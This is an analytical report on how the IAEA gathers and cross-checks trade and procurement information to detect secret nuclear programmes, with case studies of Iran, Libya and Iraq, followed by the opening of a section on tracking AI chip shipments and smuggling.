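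The firm has lost a sale and could delete the correspondence, but it has some reason to report the enquiry. Companies that break export rules risk blacklisting, the loss of their export privileges and, according to Tarvainen, penalties of up to 100 million dollars. A company that reports odd enquiries is less likely to be fooled by the next one. It can also refuse an order that looks suspicious, even if the product falls just outside the control list.

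Arland's licensing office then checks whether the trader appears in its other files. It may warn other manufacturers, and it decides whether to tell the IAEA. It might remove the firm's name from the report to protect a commercial secret, or delay the report while the police investigate.

If the report reaches the IAEA, analysts can compare the order with Bessia's declared nuclear activities. They can also search customs data from the months after March for the Corvian trader's name and HS code 9026.20. A buyer who still needs 60 transducers will probably try another seller, and if that seller agrees, the shipment may appear in the data.

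Information is lost at each step between companies and the IAEA. If companies report half of the suspicious enquiries they receive, and governments pass on half of those reports, the IAEA hears about a quarter of the enquiries.

### How weak enquiries combine

One strange email is weak evidence, since the trader may have copied the wrong specification from a catalogue, but several can provide stronger evidence. Suppose analysts think there is a 1% chance that Bessia has a secret enrichment programme, and that an enquiry of this kind is three times as likely if it does. Each independent enquiry then triples the odds that the programme exists.

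| Independent enquiries | Odds of a secret programme | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |

The calculation fails if the enquiries are not independent. If the trader sent one mistaken email to four manufacturers, all four may report it, but their reports count as only one piece of evidence and the probability should stay at about 3%. To check for this, the analysts need the original wording, dates and contact details, which a government may have removed.

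Quantities are easy to misread for the same reason. If a buyer asks five companies for 60 transducers each, the enquiries add up to 300, but the buyer probably wants only 60. If the buyer instead asks six companies for ten each, it may still want 60 and have split the order so that no seller sees the total.

Enquiries about different goods can be more revealing than repeated requests for one item. Transducers, vacuum pumps and high-strength steel all have many uses. But if buyers linked to the same address in Bessia ask for all three, and for the frequency changers that control the speed of centrifuge motors, a dairy is unlikely to explain the enquiries. Without this kind of context, it is hard to judge how important a clue is. The IAEA had picked up weak indications in Libya before the country's secret programme came to light in December 2003, but it did not know whether they were important.

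### The trade analysis unit and its outreach

In November 2004 the IAEA set up the Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit in its Department of Safeguards. Tarvainen, who headed the unit, explains that safeguards had developed around facilities and then around states, but the networks that supplied secret programmes crossed borders and involved private dealers. If the Corvian trader also bought for two other countries, its name might appear once in each of three country files without anyone noticing that the three entries were linked.

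The unit brought together all the Agency's information on procurement networks, investigated the known networks and looked for new ones. It also kept a long-term record of past cases, which is useful in an organisation where most professional staff leave after about seven years.

Companies and licensing offices held much of the information the IAEA needed, so in 2006 it began a procurement outreach programme, inviting governments one by one to share what they had. By the end of 2007 it had contacted about 20 states. Several were already supplying details of refused exports and of enquiries that companies had not fulfilled, on the understanding that the IAEA would keep them confidential.

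Outsiders have little information beyond that early count. A newer figure would most naturally appear in the annual safeguards report to the Board, but most of that report is restricted. In the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), for example, the Secretariat asked the Board to release only the safeguards statement and its accompanying background and summary. The chapter on information analysis is restricted.

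The work has continued, with roughly 90 trade reports in 2017, but the unit's present form is less clear. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* lists 26 plans for which the Department of Safeguards wanted outside support. None has "trade" in its title, and the closest is called "Information Analysis". Trade analysis may now be part of that wider activity, although the list is weak evidence of how the IAEA organises its staff.

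### What the IAEA does not receive by right

No safeguards agreement requires a state to tell the IAEA about an enquiry or a refused export. The Additional Protocol covers completed exports of listed equipment and confirmations of imports of the same equipment. Since 2005 the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its members, has repeatedly issued non-binding invitations for states to cooperate with the Agency's work on nuclear supply and procurement.

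The most obvious gap in the IAEA's information is denial notices. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group inform each other when they refuse an export, so that the buyer cannot take the same order to another member. A complete set of these notices would show which sensitive goods a country had tried and failed to buy from most of the world's main suppliers. The IAEA did not receive them regularly in 2009 and apparently still does not, since the Group has announced no arrangement for sharing them. Individual members can choose to give the Agency their own notices, as some did through the outreach programme.

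The Secretariat had tried to broaden the flow of information through Committee 25, a committee of the Board that met between 2005 and 2007 to consider ways to strengthen safeguards. It proposed that the Board ask every member state to volunteer information on exports of specified equipment and non-nuclear material, procurement enquiries, export denials and relevant reports from commercial suppliers. Although the request would not have been binding, the committee could not agree on any specific recommendations.

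This failed even though the Board had accepted voluntary export reporting in 1993, perhaps because the earlier scheme dealt with sales that governments had allowed, whereas a list of enquiries and denials in effect casts suspicion on the countries it names. A country that often appeared on the list might have to explain purchases it never made.

Janssens and colleagues, who want the IAEA to analyse reports of enquiries, denials and export violations together, acknowledge companies' fear that such reports could expose industrial secrets. They reply that negotiators overcame the same fear when they drafted the NPT in the 1960s, that the Additional Protocol already requires the Agency to protect confidential data, and that companies could be asked for their consent. Some firms might agree readily, because a reputation for careful exporting helps them commercially.

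Because there is no general duty to report suspicious enquiries, an analyst can conclude very little from an absence of reports. If the IAEA has no reports of such enquiries from Bessia, buyers there may have made none, or they may have approached companies in countries that do not share this information. Some governments may also know little about their own trade. Tarvainen mentions free-trade zones, where controls may be minimal, and states with poorly developed export controls.

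### The forged Niger documents

The IAEA also has to consider whether the information it receives is true. The best-known false report was that Niger had sold uranium to Iraq. On 4 February 2003, a week after President Bush repeated a British report that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, the United States gave the Agency copies of letters and other papers about the supposed sale. American officials said they could not confirm the reports.

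The IAEA's Iraq team, under Jacques Baute, compared the papers with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and found that the form, contents and signatures did not match. One letter from October 2000 carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another, supposedly from the president, cited the constitution of 1965, although Niger had adopted a new one in 1999. An internet search was enough to find some of these mistakes.

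The team also asked Iraq for its account. Iraqi officials described a February 1999 visit by one of their diplomats to Niger and other African countries, which they thought might have started the story. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic and that outside experts agreed.

The sale was also hard to reconcile with the physical trade. The papers described 500 tonnes of uranium a year, about a sixth of what Niger's two mines produced. French-led companies ran the mines and had customers waiting for the output, so a diversion of that size should have shown up as a shortfall in their production and shipping records. A forger can invent a letter fairly easily, but would struggle to alter the accounts of a mine, a shipping line and several electricity companies.

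The forged documents were worthless as evidence either way, so exposing them did not settle every question about Iraq and Niger. A British inquiry in 2004 found that the British government's assessment rested on other intelligence about the 1999 visit, and considered that assessment well founded. The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

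Even a genuine record of a refused or seized order can mislead, because it shows what a buyer wanted but may leave the purpose in dispute. In 2001 Jordan intercepted high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had ordered, and the CIA judged that they were for centrifuges. After examining Iraqi documents and workshops, the IAEA found no evidence that the tubes were for anything except rockets.

### When states choose what to share

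Some governments object to the IAEA's use of intelligence even when the documents are genuine, because states choose what to hand over and may choose for political reasons. Russia pressed this point in the debate about how the IAEA evaluates each state as a whole. After members asked for clarification in 2013, the Secretariat produced the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

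The Agency says it treats information from other states as only one input. According to its 2019 safeguards report, it evaluates all available relevant information, but follows uniform procedures and bases its conclusions on its own verification activities and findings. A tip can lead the Agency to ask questions or send inspectors to check it.

The IAEA also looks for agreement between sources. In November 2011 it reported that more than ten states had given it information about possible weapons work in Iran, including procurement and financial records. It judged the information credible overall because the technical details, people and dates were consistent, and because some of it matched the Agency's own findings. The states may not have been independent sources, however, since allies share intelligence and may all have relied on the same document.

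Iran complained that it could not examine the originals. In 2008 the IAEA acknowledged that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. This lack of access is a serious drawback because the accused state is often best able to identify a forgery. But a government that lets the Agency show that state a document may expose the person who supplied it.

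The IAEA's procedures deal better with false information than with missing information. Suppose buyers from Bessia and Corvia each make 12 suspicious enquiries. Suppliers report nine from Bessia, which they distrust, and one from Corvia, which is an ally. Inspectors can visit Bessia and may find that all nine have innocent explanations, but they have little reason to ask about the 11 unreported enquiries from Corvia. Trade data and declarations partly remedy this, because the IAEA can search them without waiting for a government to report a suspicion.

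### Approving sales to Iran in advance

For ten years, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the UN Security Council endorsed in Resolution 2231, required governments to get the Council's approval before allowing most transfers of nuclear or dual-use goods to Iran. Governments therefore had to disclose these proposed sales before anything shipped. They sought approval through the procurement channel, which covered both of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists and so included the pressure transducers that Annex II leaves out.

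According to *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017), by the Joint Commission's Procurement Working Group, a company first applied to its own government, which sent a proposal to the Security Council. The proposal described the item, named the exporter and importer, and stated where and how the buyer would use it. An Iranian authority had to sign a certificate confirming this use, and the seller's government needed the right to verify the use.

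The Council passed each proposal to an EU-coordinated working group of the parties to the deal: Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and, until it withdrew in 2018, the United States.

| Step | Working days allowed |
|---|---|
| The working group reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation | 20, or 30 with an extension |
| Two members may refer a recommended refusal to the Joint Commission, which oversaw the deal | 5 |
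| The Joint Commission decides on a referred proposal | 10 |
| The Security Council approves or refuses | 5 |

Approval required consensus in the working group, so one member could block a sale. With an extension but no referral, a decision could take 35 working days, or seven weeks. The average was slightly longer, at 50 calendar days.

The procurement channel attracted far less business than expected. It had received only 16 proposals by mid-June 2017, according to *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* (Institute for Science and International Security). The total was 51 in the *Tenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Kridelka, 2020) and 52 in the *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Frazier, 2024). Five states submitted all 52. The Council approved 37 and refused five, and the proposing states withdrew ten. The working group kept meeting with almost nothing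 to review, and had met 99 times by the time of the *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (United Nations, 2025).

The Washington Institute's *Iran’s Procurement Channel (Part 1)* attributes the low numbers partly to banks' reluctance to finance sales to Iran and to exporters' ignorance of the rules. It also suggests that Iranian buyers may have kept using their old smuggling networks. Iran had insisted during the negotiations that the exporting state be responsible for seeking approval, so an Iranian importer could accept goods that had bypassed the channel and blame the seller's government.

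Some goods bypassed the approval process. In April 2018 the United Arab Emirates told the UN that it had seized four shipments of dual-use items bound for Iran between May 2016 and December 2017. They contained 40 pieces of tungsten, a mass spectrometer, ten capacitors and a titanium rod. If a register lists every approved sale, a controlled item missing from it is strong evidence of a violation. Ordinary customs data lack this advantage because most of the transducer sales they record, for example, are lawful.

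Someone still has to establish that the item is controlled. The country that made the spectrometer said the device met the criteria, but was still reviewing the case. According to the Washington Institute, the UN Secretariat also reached no finding on carbon fibre and 50 tons of aluminium alloys that Iran had received outside the channel, although the United States had said both needed approval.

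The rules also limited what the IAEA saw. Under procedures published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2016), the working group shared a proposal with the Agency only if the stated use was nuclear, and could invite it to observe part of a meeting. If a buyer wanted transducers for a secret workshop but said they were for a dairy, the proposal would not have gone to the IAEA under this rule. The exporting government would have been responsible for checking that the dairy was the real destination.

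### After UN sanctions returned

On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. This started the 30-day "snapback" process, which restores the earlier UN sanctions unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. The Council did not, and the three governments say the sanctions returned in late September. China, Russia and Iran call the step void and say Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025).

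The channel is closed whether or not snapback took effect. Under Resolution 2231, snapback ended the provisions for reviewing proposals. If the Russian and Chinese reading is right, those provisions instead lapsed three weeks later. No government had submitted a proposal in the channel's final months.

For those who accept snapback, the restored sanctions bar most of this trade, and a Security Council committee and a panel of experts who investigate violations should be monitoring it. Neither body has worked properly. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) described the legal dispute that had left both without members to run them, and The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported in September 2026 that the committee still had no chair.

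The Council had never managed to appoint the experts, because appointments required consensus. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). Eleven members had voted for the extension. The mandate was due to expire on 26 September (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). A government that stops a suspicious order from Iran can still tell the IAEA, but no longer has a UN panel to investigate the sale.

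## Following up a mismatch, and what past cases revealed

Suppose a customs record shows that a company in Arland shipped 150 thin-walled steel tubes to Bessia in March. The tubes are the right size for centrifuge rotors, but Arland's declaration for that quarter reads "Nothing to declare". Arland may have forgotten an entry, sold ordinary tubing or hidden a sale. To find out which, the IAEA can take a series of steps, each more demanding for the state than the last.

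| Step | What the IAEA does | What might settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rule out clerical error | Searches other quarters, corrected entries and neighbouring customs codes | The tubes appear in Arland's next declaration |
| 2. Ask the state authority | Queries the declaration in writing or at a meeting | Arland finds an exporter it had overlooked and files a correction |
| 3. Request amplification under Article 2.c of the Additional Protocol | Asks Arland to clarify what it declared | Drawings show that the tubes are for hydraulic cylinders |
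| 4. Raise a question or inconsistency under Article 4.d | Describes the conflict and invites Arland to resolve it | The licence file shows who bought the tubes and why |
| 5. Seek access | Sends inspectors to a relevant location | Inspectors find the tubes and see what they are for |
| 6. Report to the Board | Describes the unresolved matter to member governments | The Board presses the state to act, or reports it to the UN Security Council |

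Goodman and Stern explain that the country officer, the IAEA official who follows a particular state, may send the letters in steps 3 and 4. One letter, under Article 2.c, covers information that the state has already provided, so the IAEA could use it to ask Arland to explain its "Nothing to declare". The other, under Article 4.d, covers any question or inconsistency, including one that arises from someone else's records.

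Article 4.d also protects the state. The IAEA must normally give it a chance to explain before asking for access, and may not draw a conclusion until it has had that chance. But the state can only give a useful explanation if it knows what it has to explain. Quoting the customs record in the letter would show Arland what the Agency has seen and let it prepare papers to fit, while a vague letter may leave an honest official unable to find the right shipment.

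Most of this correspondence is confidential, but the Board reports on Libya describe a routine exchange. Libya, which was cooperating with the IAEA, filed its first protocol declarations on 26 May 2004. The IAEA sent written comments on 30 June, and the two sides met in July. Libya's revised declarations reached the IAEA on 2 August, 68 days after the first filing.

Access can show whether the goods are where the state says they are. It cannot show that no others exist elsewhere.

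If the matter goes to the Board, member governments decide how serious it is. The Board found Libya in non-compliance in March 2004 but praised its cooperation, and ElBaradei (2004) passed the finding to the Security Council by letter "for information purposes only". Iran's case took longer. The Board discussed the first report on Iran's failures in June 2003, and the IAEA (2006) sent its reports and resolutions to the Council almost three years later.

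### States without a protocol

In a state without an Additional Protocol, the IAEA cannot use steps 3 and 4 or the access that the protocol provides. The IAEA says in its report for 2019 that it still has the authority to check whether such a state's declarations are correct and complete, but that its tools are limited. It can query an accounting report, question the exporting state, or request a special inspection, which goes beyond routine inspections. If the state refuses the inspection, as North Korea did in 1993, the Agency can then only take the matter to its Board.

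Without an additional protocol in force, inspectors need a state's consent to visit a site it has no duty to declare. This was the case in Iran in February 2003, when the IAEA asked to see a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, which had made centrifuge parts. Iran first refused, then let inspectors into part of the building in March and all of it in May, but didn't allow them to take samples until August. By then someone had removed walls and repainted much of the site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*. In November, the IAEA reported that the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium.

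### Iran's uranium from China

In 1991 Iran imported 1,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride, 400 kg of uranium tetrafluoride and 400 kg of uranium dioxide, all made from natural uranium. These compounds are pure enough for full safeguards accounting, so Iran should have filed an inventory change report within about two months, but it filed nothing. By 2003 it was keeping the material at an undeclared laboratory in Tehran, where it had turned most of the tetrafluoride into uranium metal in 2000.

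The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) reports that the supplier had "only recently" confirmed the transfers, after "repeated Agency enquiries". When ElBaradei visited Iran in February 2003, the IAEA raised the subject and Iran admitted receiving the uranium. It filed the missing report on 15 April, about 12 years after the import. The IAEA did not name the supplier, but a US State Department official told the Arms Control Association that it was China.

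Iran argued that its safeguards agreement did not require it to report imports of less than one effective kilogram. The IAEA replied that this threshold applies only to advance notice. Iran's reading would have let it import nine tonnes of natural uranium at a time without ever telling the Agency.

China had a better excuse because it had no comprehensive safeguards agreement. Its only relevant commitment was its pledge to report nuclear exports, made in a letter dated 15 November 1991 that reached the IAEA two weeks later. The Board report gives only 1991 as the date of the uranium shipment, which may have come before or after the pledge. American officials were already worried about Chinese nuclear sales to Iran in October, but the testimony in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Investigating Chinese Nuclear Assistance to Iran* concerned technology and does not help date the uranium.

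In any case, the Chinese pledge would not have covered this shipment. The pledge applied only above one effective kilogram, and the 1.8 tonnes of compounds contained about 1.3 tonnes of uranium, or 0.13 effective kilograms. China could therefore have kept its pledge while the IAEA received no report from either country.

This case is the closest in the public record to a discovery made by comparing an exporter's information with an importer's. But neither side had filed a report, so the IAEA's matching software had nothing to compare. Somebody at the Agency must have had a reason to keep asking the supplier. The Board report does not give that reason, which could have been a trade record, an intelligence tip or something an inspector saw.

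After Iran admitted the import, inspectors could compare the declared amounts with the material itself. In March 2003 they noticed that one of the two small hexafluoride cylinders was lighter than declared. Iran said that 1.9 kg had escaped through leaking valves on the two cylinders. The IAEA's follow-up report that August, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), records that Iran also blamed evaporation in a storeroom that reached 55°C in summer. By November Iran had admitted using some of the imported gas to test centrifuges.

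Weighing the individual cylinders revealed the missing gas, which was only 0.19% of the 1,000 kg shipment. A matching program that ignored differences of up to 0.2%, as the invented scoring formula for uranium shipments did, would not have flagged it.

While checking that shipment, inspectors also found undeclared work with uranium from an older import. A sample of tetrafluoride from the Tehran laboratory contained depleted uranium, although Iran's declared inventory included none. Iran then said that scientists had made tetrafluoride in laboratory experiments around 1990, using depleted uranium dioxide that it had imported in 1977.

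### Libya's reported and unreported uranium

Libya reported most of its largest uranium purchase. Between 1978 and 1981 it bought 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger, containing 1,587 tonnes of uranium. It reported the 1,000 tonnes of uranium that arrived after its safeguards agreement entered into force in July 1980.

Libya could legally keep the other 587 tonnes, more than a third of the uranium, in a desert store without reporting them. A state's initial inventory report covers only purer material, so it did not have to include concentrate that Libya already owned. Libya gave the IAEA the full total after it renounced its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003.

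The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2004) reports that documents from the two companies that produced the concentrate confirmed the total. A second Board report with the same title, from August 2004, describes how inspectors checked the material itself that July. They counted all 6,367 drums, tested 160 at random for natural uranium, and weighed and sampled another 23. The weights agreed with Libya's declarations, and later analysis confirmed the contents. If 2% of the drums had held something else, a random sample of 183 would have had about a 1 in 40 chance of missing them all.

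Libya concealed several smaller transfers. In 1985 it sent about 100 kg of concentrate to the Soviet Union and received 56 kg of uranium in return. The uranium came in four chemical forms, as samples for a conversion plant that Libya was thinking of buying. Libya should have reported the purer compounds but did not. The Soviet Union had promised in 1974 to report some nuclear exports, but if its pledge had the same threshold as China's, this shipment was far too small to be covered. The IAEA learned of the shipment from Libya nearly 19 years later. Inspectors then verified the masses of three of the four compounds and found them consistent with Libya's shipping documents.

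Libya also bought uranium hexafluoride through the secret supply network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who helped build his country's enrichment programme. Two small cylinders arrived in September 2000 and a large one in February 2001. Libya reported none of them until it confessed. It said it had originally agreed to buy 20 tonnes but had received only these three cylinders, which together held roughly two tonnes.

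The IAEA never publicly established where this material came from. It analysed the impurities in the gas and compared them with databases of similar material, but found no match. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2008) says that the agency did trace the cylinders' route. Members of the network supported Libya's account of the quantity, but they had taken part in the sale and may have had reasons to understate what they had supplied.

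Customs records in two countries can match and still be wrong if both were copied from a false label. In 2002 Libya obtained 16 kg of uranium compounds for use as laboratory standards. Labels on most of the bottles identified the contents as non-nuclear. Libya had no invoices or shipping papers for them, and when it eventually named the supplier, authorities in the country where the company claimed to be based said that the labels were false. Laboratory analysis showed that the bottles held depleted uranium.

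### Parts for 10,000 centrifuges

The Khan network also sold Libya the machines to enrich its uranium. In 1997 Libya received 20 complete early L-1 centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200. In September 2000 it received two more advanced L-2 centrifuges. It then ordered 5,000 L-2s and later doubled the order. Parts began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002, but they never included the rotors.

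Khan's network got its designs from one source, while middlemen divided the manufacturing among companies in several countries and arranged delivery. The IAEA's 2008 report lists 13 countries involved: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Korea, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

Few of these governments had to report such exports to the IAEA at the time. Only 40 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol at the end of 2003. According to the IAEA's safeguards statement for 2004, protocols for Germany, Italy, South Korea and Spain entered into force that year, after Libya had given up its programme. Malaysia did not sign one until 2005. Libya had no protocol either, so it did not have to confirm any imports of equipment.

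Better reporting might not have exposed Libya as the buyer. A company that sold motors to a trader in Dubai could honestly name Dubai as the destination. The IAEA might then have received a dozen export entries for the same enrichment plant, none of them listing Libya. An analyst would have had to notice that companies in several countries were sending goods suitable for centrifuges to the same few traders.

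In October 2003, authorities seized the cargo ship BBC China, which was carrying centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia to Libya. The seizure resulted from intelligence work. According to Tarvainen, some governments had been following signs of the Libyan programme for a while.

Libya began changing course before the seizure. The Wisconsin Project's *Libya's Nuclear Update* (2004) dates its secret talks with the United States and Britain from March 2003, seven months earlier. But the seizure probably showed Libyan officials how much the two governments knew. Libya announced on 19 December that it would dismantle the programme.

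The authorities who searched the ship overlooked one container of L-2 parts, which reached Libya in March 2004. By then Libya was cooperating, and it told the IAEA that the container had arrived. This is a rare case of an importing state reporting equipment that no exporter had declared.

After the confession, the IAEA checked Libya's account against several independent sources. The state that had supplied the first centrifuges confirmed the deliveries, and other governments helped trace the parts. Members of the network gave interviews, and Libya provided details of its payments. Particles of enriched uranium on the equipment were also evidence of its history, and such particles are much harder to fake than an invoice. Libya said that they had come with the imported machines. In May 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA some centrifuge components to sample, and the results helped convince the Agency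 that Libya was right.

### Timelines that changed

In December 2003, Libya gave the IAEA its first account of its nuclear programme, a four-page timeline. The timeline dated the decision to "reinvigorate" the programme to 1995 and the first centrifuge deliveries to 1997, and left out earlier dealings with the Khan network.

In early 2007 members of the network told the IAEA about earlier contacts. Libya then acknowledged that one of its officials had met Khan in January 1984. It also acknowledged that further meetings had led to a deal by January 1991, under which it received some drawings and components. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* notes that contact began about ten years earlier than Libya had previously admitted.

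Trade evidence helped test the new version. The IAEA examined shipping documents and manufacturers' correspondence about the 1991 deal. Libya said UN sanctions in 1992 had interrupted the purchase and left much of the equipment in Dubai. Iranian scientists confirmed that they had seen this equipment and received some of it. Some of the equipment Libya had ordered was therefore in Iran's programme, which an analyst with only the Libyan file could hardly have guessed.

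The timeline also omitted attempts to buy designs for other nuclear plants. Libya had two boxes of microfiche with plans for a fuel laboratory, a plant to separate plutonium from used fuel, and two related facilities. The IAEA traced some of the engineers who had worked on the designs in 1986. They knew that the work was secret and that the plants were for a hot, dry climate, but not who the client was. One government said it had issued no licence to export such technology to Libya. The engineers' files would not have revealed the destination either, because the middleman had kept it from them.

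Iran also changed its chronology. In February 2003 officials said they began developing centrifuges in 1997, using published information and computer simulations. IAEA specialists who visited in June recognised the machines as an early European design. They also judged that nobody could have reached that stage without testing the machines with uranium gas. In August Iran moved the start of the programme back to 1985 and said it received drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987. The IAEA reported that in November 2007 Iran handed over a copy of a confidential letter about the purchase, dated 28 February 1987.

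The IAEA uses two levels of confidence for a state's account. The account is "consistent" if it agrees with itself, the IAEA's findings and all other available information. It is "not inconsistent" if the IAEA has too little information to confirm it but no credible evidence against it.

Exporters' records seem to have helped raise confidence in Libya's accounts, but were not always enough. Libya's account of its L-2 order received the higher rating. For that order, the IAEA had equipment, environmental samples, interviews, and payment and shipping records. Libya's account of a conversion plant bought from a Japanese company also received the higher rating, partly because the manufacturers provided information. Its account of early centrifuge work, for which few documents survived, received the lower rating. The IAEA had some shipping papers for the 1991 deal with Khan, but Libya's account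 of that deal still received the lower rating, perhaps because Libya had so few records of its own.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq bought Trigger List and dual-use goods for its secret weapons programme. At the time, neither Iraq nor the exporting governments had to tell the IAEA about these purchases, which led governments to start reporting equipment exports in the 1990s.

The IAEA learned the extent of the programme only after the war, when the Security Council gave inspectors exceptional powers to search the country. On its fourth inspection, the IAEA examined a plant that had made uranium dioxide and uranium tetrachloride and was later to produce uranium hexafluoride for centrifuges. Bombing had badly damaged the plant, and so had an Iraqi effort to salvage the equipment and deceive the inspectors. The team could not conclude from this visit that the work had a military purpose.

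The IAEA had no reports on equipment to match in Iraq, so the case was not an ordinary failure of matching. It shows what the agency missed without export reporting, but we can't infer from it how much such reporting would have revealed. The dual-use purchases would have gone unreported even under today's rules.

### How the transfers came to light

The table groups the main transfers by what first exposed them, though several exposures had more than one cause. Libya, for example, confessed after months of secret talks with two governments that already had intelligence on its programme.

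| What first exposed the transfer | Transfer | Delay before the IAEA knew |
|---|---|---|
| Routine matching of two states' reports | None of these cases | |
| IAEA enquiries to the supplier | Iran's uranium from China | About 12 years |
| Confession | Libya's Soviet uranium samples | Nearly 19 years |
| Confession | Libya's conversion plant, from 1986 | About 17 years |
| Confession | Libya's L-1 centrifuges | About 6 years |
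| Confession | Libya's uranium hexafluoride from the Khan network | About 3 years |
| Seizure based on intelligence | L-2 centrifuge parts aboard the BBC China | Weeks or months |
| Interviews with network members | Libya's 1991 deal with Khan | About 16 years |
| Inspection after a war | Iraq's equipment purchases | Years, depending on the purchase |

### Have cross-checks detected anomalies?

The table seems to contradict Goodman and Stern, who say that cross-checking exports and imports is useful for detecting anomalies and driving investigations. They do not name a state or shipment to support this. As US government and national laboratory specialists, they may have known of examples they could not publish, but readers cannot check them.

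The Board cases are a poor test of the claim. Most of the transfers took place when few states had protocols, so the IAEA had hardly any equipment declarations to compare. The Board also hears only about the most serious problems. If an IAEA query leads Arland to add 150 forgotten tubes to its declaration, the cross-check has worked, but the Director General has no reason to report it to the Board.

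Three countries are also too few to show much. If matching were the first thing to expose one in four secret programmes, the chance that it would expose none of three first would be 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. If it were the first to expose half of them, the chance would be about 13%. The record is therefore some evidence against matching as the main way of finding secret programmes, but little evidence about whether it sometimes helps.

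For nuclear material, good public evidence shows that matching detects ordinary anomalies. Nardi's figures from the 1980s include hundreds of foreign shipments that remained unmatched and required inquiries. The figures do not show whether any of those inquiries revealed a concealed transfer.

Goodman and Stern also claim that timelines built partly from declared exports and other trade data have contradicted what the IAEA had been told. Libya and Iran both revised their timelines under questioning, but members of the Khan network prompted Libya's revision, and the main challenge to Iran's account came from specialists who had examined the centrifuges. Shipping papers served mainly to check the new accounts. The public record contains more evidence of trade records confirming revised accounts than prompting them.

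Cross-checks probably lead to many small corrections that stay confidential. At least 146 states now have additional protocols, and each must send the IAEA four export declarations a year, which makes at least 584 in total. If one in 50 contained an error that a cross-check revealed, the IAEA would correct about a dozen a year without outsiders knowing. The safeguards report for 2019 has combined figures on protocol reporting, but they are in the restricted part.

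Even the published part can leave out the reasons for a result. In its summary for 2019, the IAEA mentions one state for which it could no longer conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, but it does not name the state or explain what had changed. An unexplained import could have caused this, but so could a war that kept inspectors out.

A major success would be harder to hide, because if matching exposed a secret enrichment plant, the Director General would probably have to tell the Board, and such reports often become public. The first one on Iran's uranium was dated 6 June 2003, and the Board released it 13 days later. However, such a report may leave out the clue that started the investigation. The phrase "repeated Agency enquiries" in the Iranian case is equally consistent with a trade analyst's discovery and a tip from a foreign government.

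The IAEA could make the claim easier to test, without naming anyone, by publishing how many letters it sends each year under Articles 2.c and 4.d, how many were prompted by a mismatch in trade records, and how many led a state to correct its declaration.

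## Records of AI chip shipments and the discrepancies found in them

Nuclear exporters must report at least some of their sales to an international agency. No one has to do the same for AI chips, although the United States restricts who may buy them. Most records of where the chips go therefore stay with the companies that make, sell and use them.

An AI chip is a processor that can do the very large number of simultaneous simple calculations needed to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and most of those come from one American company, Nvidia. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts Nvidia's share of the market at 80% to 95%. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful chips to China. A Chinese buyer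 who can't get them under licence has a reason to pay someone elsewhere to order them under a false description or for a false end user.

### From the chip factory to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips but other companies make them. A factory, usually in Taiwan, prints many chips on a silicon wafer. A packaging plant cuts up the wafer and joins each chip to its memory, and another plant mounts the package on a circuit board. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro then typically puts eight GPUs into one machine. The server may pass through several distributors and resellers before it reaches a data centre.

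| Step | Typical records | Who holds them | When a government sees them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Batch and wafer numbers, production logs | The factory and the chip designer | When chips cross a border, as a customs entry |
| Packaging plant | Serial numbers, test results, delivery notes | The plant and the chip designer | When chips cross a border |
| Server assembler | A list of the chips in each server, invoices | The assembler | At export, in a customs entry and any licence file |
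| Distributor or reseller | Purchase orders, invoices, statements naming the end user | The buyer and the seller | In a licence application or an investigation |
| Data centre | Inventory, electricity bills, warranty claims, software registrations | The operator, the chip maker and software suppliers | Rarely, unless officials inspect or investigate |

The serial number is the most useful of these records because it identifies one chip, even if the invoice is false. If the owner later returns a faulty chip under warranty or registers software for it, the manufacturer can compare the owner's address with the record of the original sale. But an owner who knows the chip is contraband can avoid doing either.

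US officials see little of this chain. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia never passes through US customs, even when US export rules apply to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces those rules, had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia when Grunewald and Fist wrote. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments also reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China.

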